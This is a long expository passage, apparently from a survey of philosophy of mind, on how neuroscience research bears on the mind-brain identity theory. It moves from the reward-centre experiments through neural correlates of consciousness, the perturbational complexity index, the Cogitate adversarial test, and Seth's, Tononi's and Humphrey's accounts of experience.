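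In 1950 the psychiatrist Robert Heath and his team at Tulane University began stimulating the brains of conscious patients, hoping to treat schizophrenia. Four patients stimulated in the septal area, deep in the front of the brain, described the experience in words such as "euphoric" and "pleasant", but Heath was more interested in alertness and missed the significance. A few years later, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University were implanting electrodes in rats when one missed its target and ended up near the septal area. The rat behaved as if the stimulation were a reward. In later experiments, rats could press a bar to stimulate themselves, and one did so 7,500 times in 12 hours. The strongest effects came from a bundle of fibres called the median forebrain bundle, and in 1956 Olds wrote of "pleasure centers" in the brain. From the late 1950s, other researchers looked for the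 chemical involved, at first favouring noradrenaline. In the 1970s most switched to dopamine, because drugs that blocked dopamine reduced the bar-pressing while depleting noradrenaline didn't.

Wright and colleagues reasoned that if heuristic identity theory were right, the early papers should contain statements like "pleasure is activity in the median forebrain bundle". They found none. The scientists wrote that brain activity correlated with reward, that reward had a location in the brain, or that stimulation produced a rewarding effect, all claims a dualist could accept.

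Wright and colleagues then re-examined the cases that supporters of HIT had used. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues reported that the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain, is "selectively involved" in perceiving faces. McCauley later described them as identifying the perception of faces with activity in that area. Wright and colleagues object that the identity claim was McCauley's, not theirs. They also say that supporters of HIT switch between two senses of "identify". Scientists identify a brain area when they pick it out and work out what it does, but doing so does not imply that the area or its activity is identical with anything mental. Nor does locating a process in the brain make it identical with the brain. Descartes located the soul's main seat in the pineal gland but was not an identity theorist. If supporters of HIT mean strict identity, they have therefore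 misdescribed what scientists say. If they also count correlation and location as identity, HIT is no longer an identity theory.

The dilemma is serious, but the scientists' wording is less decisive evidence than it looks. Few researchers write "is identical with" in a laboratory report, and someone can reason from an identity without stating it. Neither side has carried out the better test, which is to check whether researchers transferred findings from one description to the other in ways that a claim about location would not have justified. Supporters of HIT can also answer the point about location, because identity theorists identify pain with an activity of the brain, not with the tissue that carries it out. In the same way, the signalling of a reward could be identical with a neuron's firing without being identical with the neuron.

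In a weaker objection, Wright and colleagues argue that true identities could not have been false, whereas those in HIT are provisional and probably false, so they can't be identities. Wright and colleagues overlook Kripke's point that people may need evidence to learn a truth that could not have been otherwise. An identity can be a guess when someone proposes it and still be necessary if it is true.

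The reward experiments also show that much of this research can proceed without settling what an animal feels. Olds and Milner found that rats would press a bar for the stimulation, but couldn't tell whether it was pleasant or simply made the rats want more. Since the 1990s, researchers have focused on what dopamine does, such as signalling the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. Wright and colleagues think that if this work supports any philosophical theory, it supports functionalism more than HIT.

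## What experiments on the brain can decide (1990–2026)

Most laboratories that study consciousness have been more cautious than Bechtel and McCauley, who wanted researchers to assume an identity and see where it led. In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, Crick and Koch (1990) started from the idea that at any moment some of the brain's activity accompanies consciousness and some does not. They asked where the relevant neurons are, whether they belong to a special type, and whether they connect or fire in a special way.

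Crick and Koch assumed that pain, sight and other kinds of experience share one basic mechanism, or a few. If so, researchers could start with the easiest case, and Crick and Koch chose vision because monkeys see much as we do. They set aside several questions, including how to define consciousness, what it is for, and whether the red you see is like the red I see. They thought nobody could judge the last question without knowing the exact neural correlate of seeing red in a human brain.

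Polák and Marvan note that Crick chose the word "correlate" because it is neutral. It leaves open whether the neural activity causes the experience, is the experience or only accompanies it, so people who disagree about that can run the same experiments. Koch, in *Towards the Neuronal Correlates of Consciousness*, defends the choice as the fastest way to make measurable progress.

*Closing in on the constitution of consciousness* (Miller, 2014) examines the standard definition of a neural correlate of consciousness (NCC), which comes from Chalmers. An NCC is the smallest neural system whose states are sufficient, under certain conditions, for the corresponding states of consciousness. It has to be the smallest because the whole brain is also sufficient for seeing red, and calling the whole brain the correlate would be uninformative. It only has to be sufficient because other neural activity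 might also produce the experience. The conditions include whatever keeps a person conscious at all, such as brainstem activity. Crick and Koch compared mistaking such activity for the basis of consciousness to thinking that the power supply is the characteristic part of a television.

### Two images and one experience

When people look at a face and then at a house, their experience changes, but so does the light entering their eyes. To find the brain activity that goes with the experience, researchers need the experience to change while the stimulus stays the same. Crick and Koch recommended binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different, unchanging image. If one eye is shown horizontal stripes and the other vertical stripes, people usually see one set and then the other, switching every second or so, rather than a grid.

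Monkeys can learn to press a different key for each image. Their switches follow a similar pattern to ours, so Crick and Koch thought it reasonable to assume that the monkeys' experience changes too. A neuron that fires steadily throughout is tracking the stimulus, while one whose firing changes when the monkey changes keys is tracking what the monkey sees.

Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues made the best-known recordings between 1989 and 1997. They found more and more cells of the second kind at later stages of visual processing:

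| Area | Share of cells that follow what the monkey reports seeing |
|---|---|
| V1 and V2, the first visual areas of the cortex | About 20 per cent |
| V4 and MT, which respond to colour, shape and motion | About 40 per cent |
| Inferotemporal cortex, which responds to whole objects | About 90 per cent |

*Enhanced perceptual selection of predicted stimulus orientations following statistical learning* describes the same increase and reports that researchers found no such cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and V1. Some cells in V4 and MT unexpectedly fired less when the monkey saw the image that normally made those cells fire most.

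Human brain scans complicate the obvious conclusion that early areas mainly register what reaches the eyes and later areas what the animal sees. According to *Tagged MEG measures binocular rivalry in a cortical network*, functional MRI signals in V1, an early area, also rise and fall with what people see. These scans track blood flow, which reflects the signals an area receives as well as the firing of its cells, so the changes in V1 may come partly from signals sent back by later areas.

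### Before, after and during

When a cell's activity follows the percept, that activity might lead to the experience, as a shift of attention towards one image would. It might also be part of the experience, or result from it, as when someone recognises the face, remembers it or decides to press a key. Miller points out that two groups of researchers distinguished these three possibilities in 2012, about a decade after he and the Finnish researcher Antti Revonsuo had raised the problem.

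Polák and Marvan distinguish the horizontal relations between successive neural events from the vertical relation between a neural event and an experience. Researchers work out the horizontal relations by removing prerequisites and consequences. They then know which event to connect with the experience, but not whether the connection is a law or an identity.

*Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex* (2025) reports recordings from 78 neurons that responded to images, in patients who had electrodes in a visual area concerned with objects. The patients saw a face with one eye and a place with the other, and 35 of the neurons responded more strongly to faces. For three sets of electrodes, a computer program could predict from the firing which image the patient would report, around 1.5 seconds before the patient pressed the button.

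This lead could mean that the activity prepares the experience, or that the patients saw the new image almost at once and waited until it was clear before pressing the button. Researchers can't tell which from the button presses. The difference matters for the identity theory, because if Φ regularly began a second before the pain, pain could not be Φ, but a psychophysical law could include a delay. So timing could count against an identity, but only if researchers could time the experience more precisely than reports allow.

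Reporting also creates brain activity of its own. In *A new no-report paradigm* (2020), researchers put a small dot in each of the two rival images and made the dots jump around. People's eyes follow the dot in the image they see, so eye movements show which image that is. Six volunteers also pressed buttons to report what they saw, and the two methods agreed 93 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then used the dots with monkeys that had never learned to report anything, and found that face cells in the inferotemporal cortex carried information about both the image the monkey saw and the one it didn't see.

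A cell can therefore follow the percept and still carry information that never reaches experience. The method also still depends partly on reports, since the researchers had to check the eye movements against button presses before relying on them.

Experiments can still rule out candidates, such as the oscillations that Crick and Koch proposed as the basis of consciousness. *Illuminating consciousness* (2026) rejects these as a neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) because they can persist during anaesthesia and dreamless sleep. This counts against a strict law linking the oscillations to consciousness as much as against the claim that the two are identical.

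### Searle's three stages

The American philosopher John Searle thought that a science of consciousness should go through three stages. Researchers first find the neural events that correlate with consciousness. They then test whether the correlation is causal, by producing the events in an unconscious person and blocking them in a conscious one. Finally, they develop a theory that explains why these events cause consciousness.

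Searle's model was the history of infection. In the 1840s the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that women in a Vienna maternity clinic died of fever more often when medical students examined them straight after dissecting corpses. In 1847 he made the students wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the death rate fell from about 18 per cent in April to about 2 per cent in June. The theory came later, when scientists identified the bacteria and worked out how they make people ill.

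Searle also objected that the monkey in a rivalry experiment is conscious throughout, so recording from it shows what changes an experience, not what makes an animal conscious. This is reasonable, although Crick and Koch had expected to learn about the general mechanism by studying one kind of experience. Searle's objection suggests that experiments comparing conscious people with unconscious ones are more important.

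For pain, the second stage can't show whether Φ causes pain, as Searle thought, or is pain. The two views differ at the third stage. Semmelweis's successors could look for the steps between the bacteria and the fever, but an identity theorist thinks there are no such steps between Φ and pain.

### Miller's tower of blocks

Miller, an Australian researcher who works on binocular rivalry, argues that switching things on and off can't even tell researchers which neural activity to call Φ. He distinguishes the neural activity that *constitutes* an experience from activity that only goes with it. Suppose pain works like this in some imaginary brain. Group A sends signals to groups B1 and B2. Activity in either B1 or B2 is enough for pain. Both of them send signals to group C, which enables the person to say "it hurts". Researchers who don't know this could easily go wrong:

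| Experiment | What the person reports | Mistaken conclusion | What is really happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence A | No pain | A is part of the pain | A only switches on B1 and B2 |
| Silence B1 | Pain | B1 is not part of the pain | B2 is enough without it |
| Stimulate A | Pain | A is part of the pain | A has switched on B1 and B2 |
| Silence C | Nothing | C is part of the pain | The person is in pain and can't say so |

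Miller compares the second experiment to the game of Jenga, in which players remove blocks from a tower until it falls. The blocks are neural correlates, and the standing tower is the experience. Researchers can remove one correlate after another until the experience disappears, and the correlates that remained just before that are the smallest sufficient set. But this set may include correlates like A, which support the experience without being part of it, and leave out correlates like B1, which were part of the experience but weren't needed to sustain it. So researchers could find the NCC exactly as Chalmers defined it without finding the activity that constitutes the experience.

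In 2007 Miller thought that no combination of recording, silencing and stimulating would solve this. By 2014 he had a partial solution, which was to silence every correlate and then stimulate them one at a time. In the imaginary brain, stimulating A alone would now produce no pain, because B1 and B2 are silent. Stimulating B1 alone would produce pain, which is strong evidence that B1 is part of the pain. Researchers would need a technique such as optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, and Miller thinks it will be a long time before they can use it safely in people.

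The solution is partial because researchers couldn't distinguish C from neurons that normally take part in the pain but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Adding either to B1 would change nothing. Miller also concedes that B1 might not work normally while everything connected to it is silent. Researchers also can't silence C for the whole experiment, because somebody has to report the pain.

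The philosopher Jakob Hohwy suggested to Miller that the leftover neurons don't matter, because a part that makes no difference to the experience can't help to explain it. Miller replied that scientists would still want to know why the brain has spare capacity and how much it has. Both seem right, because Miller's questions are about explaining the brain rather than the experience.

### Kidneys and coronary arteries

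Miller lists the objection that the same problem arises for every mechanism in the body, since biologists also use interventions, but leaves it to a longer work. The objection is partly right. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other keeps the blood clean, so by the reasoning in the table the missing kidney would never have been part of the mechanism that filters blood. If a clot blocks the arteries that feed the heart, the heart stops beating, so by the same reasoning those arteries would be part of the heartbeat.

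Physiologists avoid these mistakes because they don't rely on interventions alone. They can collect urine from each kidney separately and measure how much filtering it does. They know that a heartbeat is a contraction and how filaments in the muscle slide past one another to produce it, and they can see that the arteries only deliver the oxygen. Because they know what the whole does and can observe what each part contributes, they can distinguish the parts of the mechanism from what merely supports it.

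Researchers can do the same for the functions of pain by finding out which neurons make people pull a hand away or give a hotter stimulus a higher rating. But to say how much of the hurting a group of neurons contributes, they would need to measure that group's contribution separately, as they can by sampling urine from one kidney, and they have only the person's report of the whole pain. Miller's problem is therefore special only for pain as a feeling.

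Even a complete solution would not decide between a law and an identity. Miller himself accepts that the hard problem might remain after researchers have identified all the brain activity that constitutes consciousness.

### A magnetic pulse and its echo

Doctors often need to know whether a patient is conscious at all. Crick and Koch pointed out in 1990 that no reliable test existed even for patients under anaesthetic, who usually also receive drugs that stop them moving. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (2026) explains that recording the brain's spontaneous activity may not be enough, because similar patterns can occur with and without consciousness. Researchers therefore disturb the brain and watch how it responds. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues introduced the best-known measure of this kind, the perturbational complexity index (PCI), in *A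 Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (2013). It works in four steps.

1. A coil held against the head delivers a magnetic pulse, which excites a small patch of cortex.
2. At least 60 electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical response over the next 300 milliseconds.
3. A computer estimates which parts of the cortex responded and when, and writes the result as a grid of 1s (a response beyond chance) and 0s.
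4. The computer measures how hard it is to compress the grid, and adjusts the result for how many 1s and 0s there are.

The compression method, which Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976, breaks a sequence into pieces, each the shortest that hasn't appeared before. Sixteen 0s in a row make 2 pieces. The sequence 0101010101010101 makes 3, because it only repeats after the first two digits. The irregular sequence 0001101001000101 makes 6. A brain gets a high score only if many areas respond to the pulse in different ways, so the score is low if the response stays near the coil or if the same slow wave spreads everywhere.

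Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, tested the index on a benchmark group of 150 healthy people and brain-injured patients who could say whether they had been conscious. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error. Everyone scored above it when awake, when dreaming and under ketamine, an anaesthetic that leaves people unresponsive but often gives them vivid experiences. They scored at or below it in dreamless sleep and under the anaesthetics propofol, midazolam and xenon. The results with ketamine and dreams are the most valuable, because they suggest the index tracks experience and not just responsiveness.

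The researchers then tested 81 patients with severe brain injuries. Of these, 38 were in a minimally conscious state, meaning they showed weak or inconsistent signs of awareness, and 36 of the 38 (94.7 per cent) scored above the cut-off. The other 43 were awake but showed only reflexes. Nine of them also scored above the cut-off, and the researchers concluded that these nine might have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour didn't show.

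Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, repeated the test in Moscow with the same cut-off, 0.31. The people who analysed the recordings didn't know the diagnoses. Of 12 minimally conscious patients, 11 (92 per cent) scored above the cut-off, though with so few patients the true figure could be as low as about 62 per cent. In half of the 24 patients, the researchers could stimulate only one place, so they may have missed some complex responses. Four of the 11 patients who showed only reflexes also scored high. The researchers knew the six-month outcomes of three of these four, one of whom had become minimally conscious.

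By 2026 doctors had a simpler version that needs fewer electrodes and less computing. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026) reports that it detected 91.9 per cent of minimally conscious patients. In *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit*, Fecchio, Schreier and Cambareri (2026) used the magnetic method on a critically ill patient whom other tests had classed as unresponsive, and found signs of consciousness. This single case shows that the method can be used in intensive care, but not how often its results are correct there.

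Nobody thinks that a score of 0.31 *is* consciousness, any more than a thermometer reading is heat. But the score might measure some property of the brain that is identical with being conscious, or that a law connects with it, or that has merely gone with it so far. Possible results bear on these readings differently:

| Result | Correlation alone | A strict law | An identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every conscious person tested has the property, and no unconscious person does | Fits, but gives little reason to expect the same in new kinds of case | Expected | Expected |
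| One person is conscious without the property | The correlation is weaker than it seemed | False | False |
| The property always returns shortly before consciousness does | Fits | Fits a law that includes a delay | False |

Researchers have found the pattern in the first row, allowing for measurement error. No result in the table would support the identity over a strict law with no delay. Whether it is a law or an identity also makes no difference to the nine patients, because either way anyone who has the property is conscious, whatever their behaviour. It does matter to them whether there is more than a correlation. Like the researchers who applied adult brain signatures of pain to newborns, doctors have to assume that what holds in people who can report their experiences also holds in a different kind of brain.

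Finding out why the score falls might help with that. In *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (2021), researchers reproduced the index in rats and found that it collapsed under anaesthesia. Neurons seemed to fall silent briefly, as they do in deep sleep, which may have interrupted the response. If doctors knew that an injured brain lacked these silences, they would have better reason to trust its high score. But the silences would explain only why the response becomes less complex, so doctors would still rely on the benchmark group for the link between complexity and consciousness.

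### A test with rules agreed in advance

Experiments have rarely tested theories of consciousness against each other. A review cited in *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) found that only 15 per cent of experiments challenged a theory, and only 7 per cent tested more than one. The Cogitate consortium tried to change this by asking supporters of two rival theories to agree on an experiment, and on what would count as failure, before anyone saw the results. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*.

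According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of information when the brain suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is identical to the power of a network to affect itself as a whole, and supporters expect to find the relevant network towards the back of the brain. On this theory, silent neurons contribute to the experience as well as active ones, so removing any part of the network would change the experience, if only slightly, and Miller's spare blocks would not exist.

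The consortium studied 256 people. Researchers scanned 120 with functional MRI, measured the magnetic fields from the brains of 102, and recorded directly from the brains of 34 patients who already had electrodes implanted because of epilepsy. Everyone saw clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to spot particular pictures, but the researchers focused on pictures that were irrelevant to the task. For the scans and the magnetic recordings, researchers who supported neither theory chose the methods of analysis using a third of the data, then applied them to the rest.

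| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Which areas hold information about what people see? | The prefrontal cortex distinguished faces from objects, but held little or no information about which way a face was turned | Areas at the back distinguished both |
| What happens while a picture stays in view? | The prefrontal cortex responded when a picture appeared, but not, as predicted, when it disappeared | Some areas at the back stayed active for as long as the picture lasted, but information about which way a face was turned faded after 0.5 seconds |
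| Which areas work together? | The planned measure found no sign of the predicted link with the prefrontal cortex, though a later, exploratory one did | Neither measure found the lasting link that the theory predicts among areas at the back |

The consortium thought the missing response when a picture disappeared was the biggest problem for workspace theory. When a face gives way to a blank screen, people's experience plainly changes, so the workspace should update. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern of responses at both the start and the end of a picture. The analysis could detect that pattern, since it did so at 10 electrodes in visual areas. For integrated information theory, the biggest problem was the missing link among areas at the back of the brain. This result is less secure, since only 12 electrodes were in V1 and V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal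 cortex.

Everyone in the experiment saw every picture clearly, so the researchers never compared seeing with not seeing, and they accept that their design could not discover a neural correlate of consciousness (NCC). But if a theory says that some activity is necessary for an experience, and people have the experience without the activity, the theory is wrong about that activity. Such a result counts equally against an identity, a strict law and an exceptionless correlation. If people's experience changed from a face to a blank screen without a prefrontal burst, the change in experience is not identical to the burst and no strict law links them. A looser correlation might still hold, since the burst did occur when pictures appeared.

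If every prediction of workspace theory had come true, the results would have fitted a law as well as an identity, as the thirty scans did, and a cautious neuroscientist could have claimed only a correlation. Chalmers signed the *Nature* paper, as did Koch and the developers of the two theories, Stanislas Dehaene and Giulio Tononi. They could all sign it because the experiment tested which brain activity goes with experience, not what the connection between them is.

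Supporters of both theories can also give up some claims and keep the core. Ferrante and colleagues tested the theories' claims about particular parts of the brain, because the mathematical and computational ideas at their core are hard to test directly. A theorist could drop the claim about the prefrontal cortex and still accept the rest of workspace theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) reports that neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed, but its main lesson is about measurement, because several other theories make the same predictions about the front and back of the brain.

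*An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (2026) gives other researchers access to some of the consortium's recordings. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026), Gibbons, McBride and colleagues plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice. Researchers can record from individual neurons far more widely in animals than in people. But the animals can't say what they see, so the researchers will have to infer their experience from their behaviour.

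In 1998 Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural correlate of consciousness within 25 years. He conceded in June 2023, at the meeting in New York where the consortium first presented its results, and offered to repeat the bet for another 25 years. Closer To Truth's *Crick and Koch's Neural Correlates of Consciousness* raises the question of whether consciousness would be explained if Koch won and one group of neurons proved both necessary and sufficient for an experience. Chalmers could lose a second bet without giving up any part of his theory, because he expects such correlates to exist.

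## Predicting experience without settling identity (2016–2026)

Koch and Chalmers could bet on a neural correlate because neither had to say whether the correlate *is* the experience. Many researchers now similarly try to predict experience from the brain in increasing detail, and they leave the question of identity open or hope it will come to seem less pressing. They disagree about how to make these predictions. A recent review that *Consciousness science* cites counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness.

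### Seth's "real problem"

In 2016 the British neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed that researchers stop tackling the hard problem directly and take up what he calls the *real problem*, which is to explain, predict and control the properties of experience in terms of processes in the brain and body. In an interview with Sobrado (2024), *Anil Seth on the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, Seth said that "brute correlations are not enough". He wants links that make sense of why an experience is one way and not another.

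Seth models his approach on the study of life. According to *The Real Problem*, a review of Seth's book *Being You*, philosophers argued for about 2,500 years over what makes a thing alive, and no definition ended the argument. Biologists instead broke life down into processes such as metabolism and inheritance, and explained each in turn. People still disagree about whether a virus is alive, but hardly anyone considers the question a deep mystery. Seth hopes the hard problem will dissolve in the same way, without anyone solving it.

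He treats the level of consciousness, its contents and the experience of being a self as separate targets. To study the level, he starts from an observation by Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi that every experience is unified, in that it comes as a whole, and informative, in that it differs from a vast number of other experiences the person might have had. Brain activity during consciousness should therefore have both properties. Four neurons, each either active or silent, can illustrate this. Suppose that every pattern the neurons can produce is equally likely. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

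| How the neurons behave | Possible patterns | Variety | What one pair tells us about the other pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts independently | 16 | 4 bits | Nothing |
| All four always do the same thing | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| An even number is always active | 8 | 3 bits | 1 bit |

Independent neurons are varied but not unified, while neurons that copy one another are unified but have only two patterns between them. The neurons in the last row are as closely linked as the copies and much more varied. The magnetic-pulse index of brain complexity also gives high scores to this combination of unity and variety. Seth counts this as progress beyond correlation because the brain property resembles the property of experience it is supposed to explain.

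His preferred theory of the contents of consciousness is that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, and that what we perceive is its best guess about their causes. *The Real Problem* illustrates this with a picture of strawberries that look red although none of its pixels are red. The light that reaches the eye from a surface is the light falling on it multiplied by the fraction it reflects. Suppose a patch sends the eye 40 units of red light and 45 of green. In white light, with 100 units of each, the patch must be reflecting 40 per cent of the red and 45 per cent of the green, so it is grey. But if the rest of the scene suggests a greenish light, with 50 units of red and 100 of green, the patch must be reflecting 80 per cent of the red and only 45 per cent of the green. The brain's best guess is then a red surface, so people see red. This explains the experience and predicts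 that the strawberries will look grey if we cover everything around them. We can also control the experience by changing the background.

When Dennett compared consciousness with life, Chalmers objected that life posed only questions about function. The same objection can be made to Seth, but it is weaker against him because he sets out to explain features of experience as well as behaviour. However, the strawberry calculation explains why someone sees red rather than grey without explaining why they see anything at all. Seth acknowledged this when he told Sobrado that the predictive theory doesn't explain why a thing is conscious.

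Seth also suspects that we hold theories of consciousness to an unfair standard. Because we know experience from the inside, we may be demanding that its explanation satisfy our intuitions, which nobody expects of a theory of black holes. This seems a good reason to distrust the feeling that something is missing, but Chalmers's complaint was that nobody can derive experience from physical facts, and that does not depend on how satisfied we feel. If people stopped worrying about the hard problem, that would not show it had been a confusion, whereas in the case of life we can say which discoveries answered the vitalists.

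Seth calls himself agnostic about identity. He avoids saying that the brain causes consciousness, because the phrase suggests dualism. He thinks his work is compatible with an identity theory or with neutral monism, the view that the mental and the physical are two aspects of one underlying reality. When his colleagues stimulate a brain and the experience changes, he thinks this tests a prediction but doesn't show which of these views is right.

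### Matching the relations among experiences

In *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* (2024), the philosopher Sascha Fink points out that almost any two variables correlate a little in a finite set of data, so researchers need another way to tell which correlations matter. Structural approaches offer one by comparing the relations between experiences with the relations between brain states. The more alike two experiences are, the more alike the brain states that go with them should be.

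Suppose that volunteers rate how different three colours look from one another, from 0 (identical) to 10, and that researchers measure how much the activity in two brain areas differs from colour to colour. The numbers here are invented.

| Colours | Rated difference | Difference in area A | Difference in area B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Red and blue | 7 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Orange and blue | 8 | 4 | 3 |

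Each colour has its own pattern of activity in both areas, so a computer could learn to tell from either one which colour a volunteer is seeing. A and B may predict the colour equally well, but similar colours go with similar activity only in A. In B, the activity for red is closer to the activity for blue than to the activity for orange. A is therefore the better candidate on a structural approach, which also makes a prediction about colours that nobody has yet tested. Purple looks to most people like something between red and blue, so its activity in A should fall between theirs.

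Fink's own examples depend on differences between people. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because one has large circles around it and the other small ones. The illusion is stronger for some people than others, and researchers predicted its strength from the surface area of each person's V1, the first visual area of the cortex. People with a smaller V1 saw a stronger illusion. Other researchers studied binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and perception switches between the two. The new image often spreads across the visual field like a wave. If the activity behind the wave crosses V1 at a fixed speed, it takes longer to cross a larger V1. People with a larger V1 did see slower waves.

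Fink calls these *how-tests*, because they predict how an experience will be for a particular person. He contrasts them with studies that train a computer to recognise brain patterns without a hypothesis about why those patterns go with those experiences. The hypothesis in the wave study was that the layout of V1 corresponds to the layout of the visual field, and it could have failed.

A how-test can also explain something, since the time activity takes to cross V1 accounts for the time the wave seems to take. Fink accepts that this leaves Levine's gap open. It explains the change in the experience, but not why activity in V1 goes with any experience at all. Chalmers would expect the same results from his law of structural coherence.

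Another difficulty is that very different things can stand in the same relations. Three musical notes might differ from one another by 2, 7 and 8, exactly as the colours do, and a paint shop's computer could store the same three numbers, so nothing in the table shows that it is about colours. Supporters of the Qualia Structure programme, associated with the neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya, reply by adding more relations. They ask people to compare many kinds of experience, and they appeal to the Yoneda lemma, a mathematical result that an object is determined, for all mathematical purposes, by the whole pattern of its relations to other objects. Colours and notes might share these three differences, but they would not occupy the same place in the complete network.

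Whether this works depends on whether an experience is more than its place in the network. Fink is willing to say that it isn't, and to give up "qualia" in the sense of qualities that an experience has apart from its relations to others. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, argue more cautiously that if two people's experiences of red are the same, their similarity ratings should match, but matching ratings don't show that the experiences are the same. They want more than matching ratings because they defend a theory about what an experience is in itself.

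### An identity that starts from experience

That theory is Tononi's integrated information theory, and it asserts an identity outright. Its supporters reach the identity in four steps.

1. They look for properties that every experience has. An experience exists for the person who has it, for example, and it is specific, unified and made up of parts that stand in relations to one another.
2. They translate each property into a requirement on the physical system behind the experience, in terms of causes and effects. Since experience is unified, cutting the system in two must make a difference to what it can do to itself.
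3. They work out how the present state of each unit, and of each combination of units, constrains the system's past and future states. Together with their overlaps, these constraints form a cause–effect structure.
4. They identify the experience with that structure. Its shape is the quality of the experience, and a number, Φ (not the Φ that stood for a brain process in the case of pain), is the amount of consciousness.

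Two pairs of switches illustrate the second step. In one pair, each switch copies its partner's last position. If we cut the wires between them, we can no longer predict what either will do next, so the pair forms a whole. In the other pair, each switch repeats its own last position, so separating them changes nothing and the pair has no integrated information.

The supporters' most developed example is the experience of space. A visual scene feels extended, and Andrew Haun and Tononi argued in 2019 that this feeling consists of countless spots that overlap, contain one another and join up. They calculated that units wired to their neighbours in a grid have a cause–effect structure with the same kind of relations. Many areas at the back of the cortex contain such grids. According to the theory, space feels extended because that feeling is identical to the cause–effect structure of a grid.

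Critics of identity theories often object that they end in a *brute identity*, which asserts that two things are one without giving a reason. Hendren and colleagues think this is true of the theories of the 1950s and 1960s, and of any theory that starts with a neural process and then tries to find experience in it. They claim that their own theory avoids the problem because it starts with a description of the experience and derives the physical side of the identity from it. The two sides therefore share a structure, which is the "explanatory glue" between them. They say the identity can even seem intuitive once we have seen the method work for space, time and objects.

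The reply explains why the theory pairs an experience with one structure rather than another, which "pain is C-fibre firing" never did, but it doesn't explain why a cause–effect structure should feel like anything. In the second step, supporters assume that each property of experience has a physical counterpart. A dualist who believed in strict psychophysical laws could assume the same and reach the same pairs. In Chalmers and Jackson's terms, the identity is still epistemically primitive. Hendren and colleagues might not mind, since they hold that experience comes first, both in what exists and in what we know. That would make their identity very different from Smart's, which was supposed to leave nothing in the world except what physics describes.

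The reply is also weakest for the experiences philosophers mention most. People can describe the parts of a visual scene, but redness doesn't seem to have parts. Hendren and colleagues concede that such experiences are hard to break down by introspection and hope similarity ratings will help. The Cogitate experiments went against the theory's prediction about lasting links at the back of the brain, but did not test the identity itself.

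The British psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (2025) argues in *Phenomenal consciousness* that all identities of this sort rest on a mistake about what needs explaining. Integrated information theorists, and others who look for brain events with phenomenal properties built into them, treat the redness of an experience as a property of something in the brain. Humphrey thinks that sensations are representations, which the brain uses to keep track of what is happening to the body and how much it matters. He compares them to the printed text of *Moby Dick*, which describes a white whale but is not itself white or whale-like. In his view, nothing in the brain has to be phenomenally red for a person to have a sensation of red.

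Humphrey came to this view after working with a monkey called Helen, whose primary visual cortex his supervisor, Lawrence Weiskrantz, had removed. She seemed completely blind. Humphrey played with her, and after seven years she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor. Weiskrantz then tested a patient, DB, who had lost part of the same area on one side and said that he saw nothing in half of his visual field. When asked to guess, DB could say where objects in that half were and what shape they had, which Weiskrantz called blindsight. Humphrey concluded that perceiving the world and having sensations are different abilities, and that sensations evolved later, when animals began to monitor their own responses to stimuli and those responses turned into loops of activity inside the brain.

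Place had made a similar point about green after-images, but he drew the opposite conclusion about identity. An identity theorist can accept that no part of the brain is red and still say that having a sensation of red is the whole process of representing it, including whatever reads the representation. Humphrey's objection therefore counts much more against finding redness among the physical properties of brain tissue than against identifying the experience with an activity. His own account also has to answer a question like the one he puts to others. A text about a whale tells a story because somebody understands it, and Humphrey has to explain why the brain's reading of its own loops feels like something, when a computer can also read its own records.

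### Why we think there is a gap

In 2018 Chalmers proposed that researchers could also study the *meta-problem*, the problem of explaining why we think there is a hard problem. It counts as easy in his sense because solving it means explaining people's judgements and statements. According to *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025), these judgements include that consciousness is hard to explain, that it isn't physical, that each of us knows our own experience in a special way and can hardly know anyone else's, that your red might be my green, and that consciousness makes life worth living.

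Illusionists think that solving the meta-problem would leave no hard problem to solve. Dennett and the British philosopher Keith Frankish hold that introspection misrepresents our brain states, making them seem to have private, indescribable qualities that nothing actually has. Seth has some sympathy with a weaker version, in which consciousness exists but is not what we take it to be.

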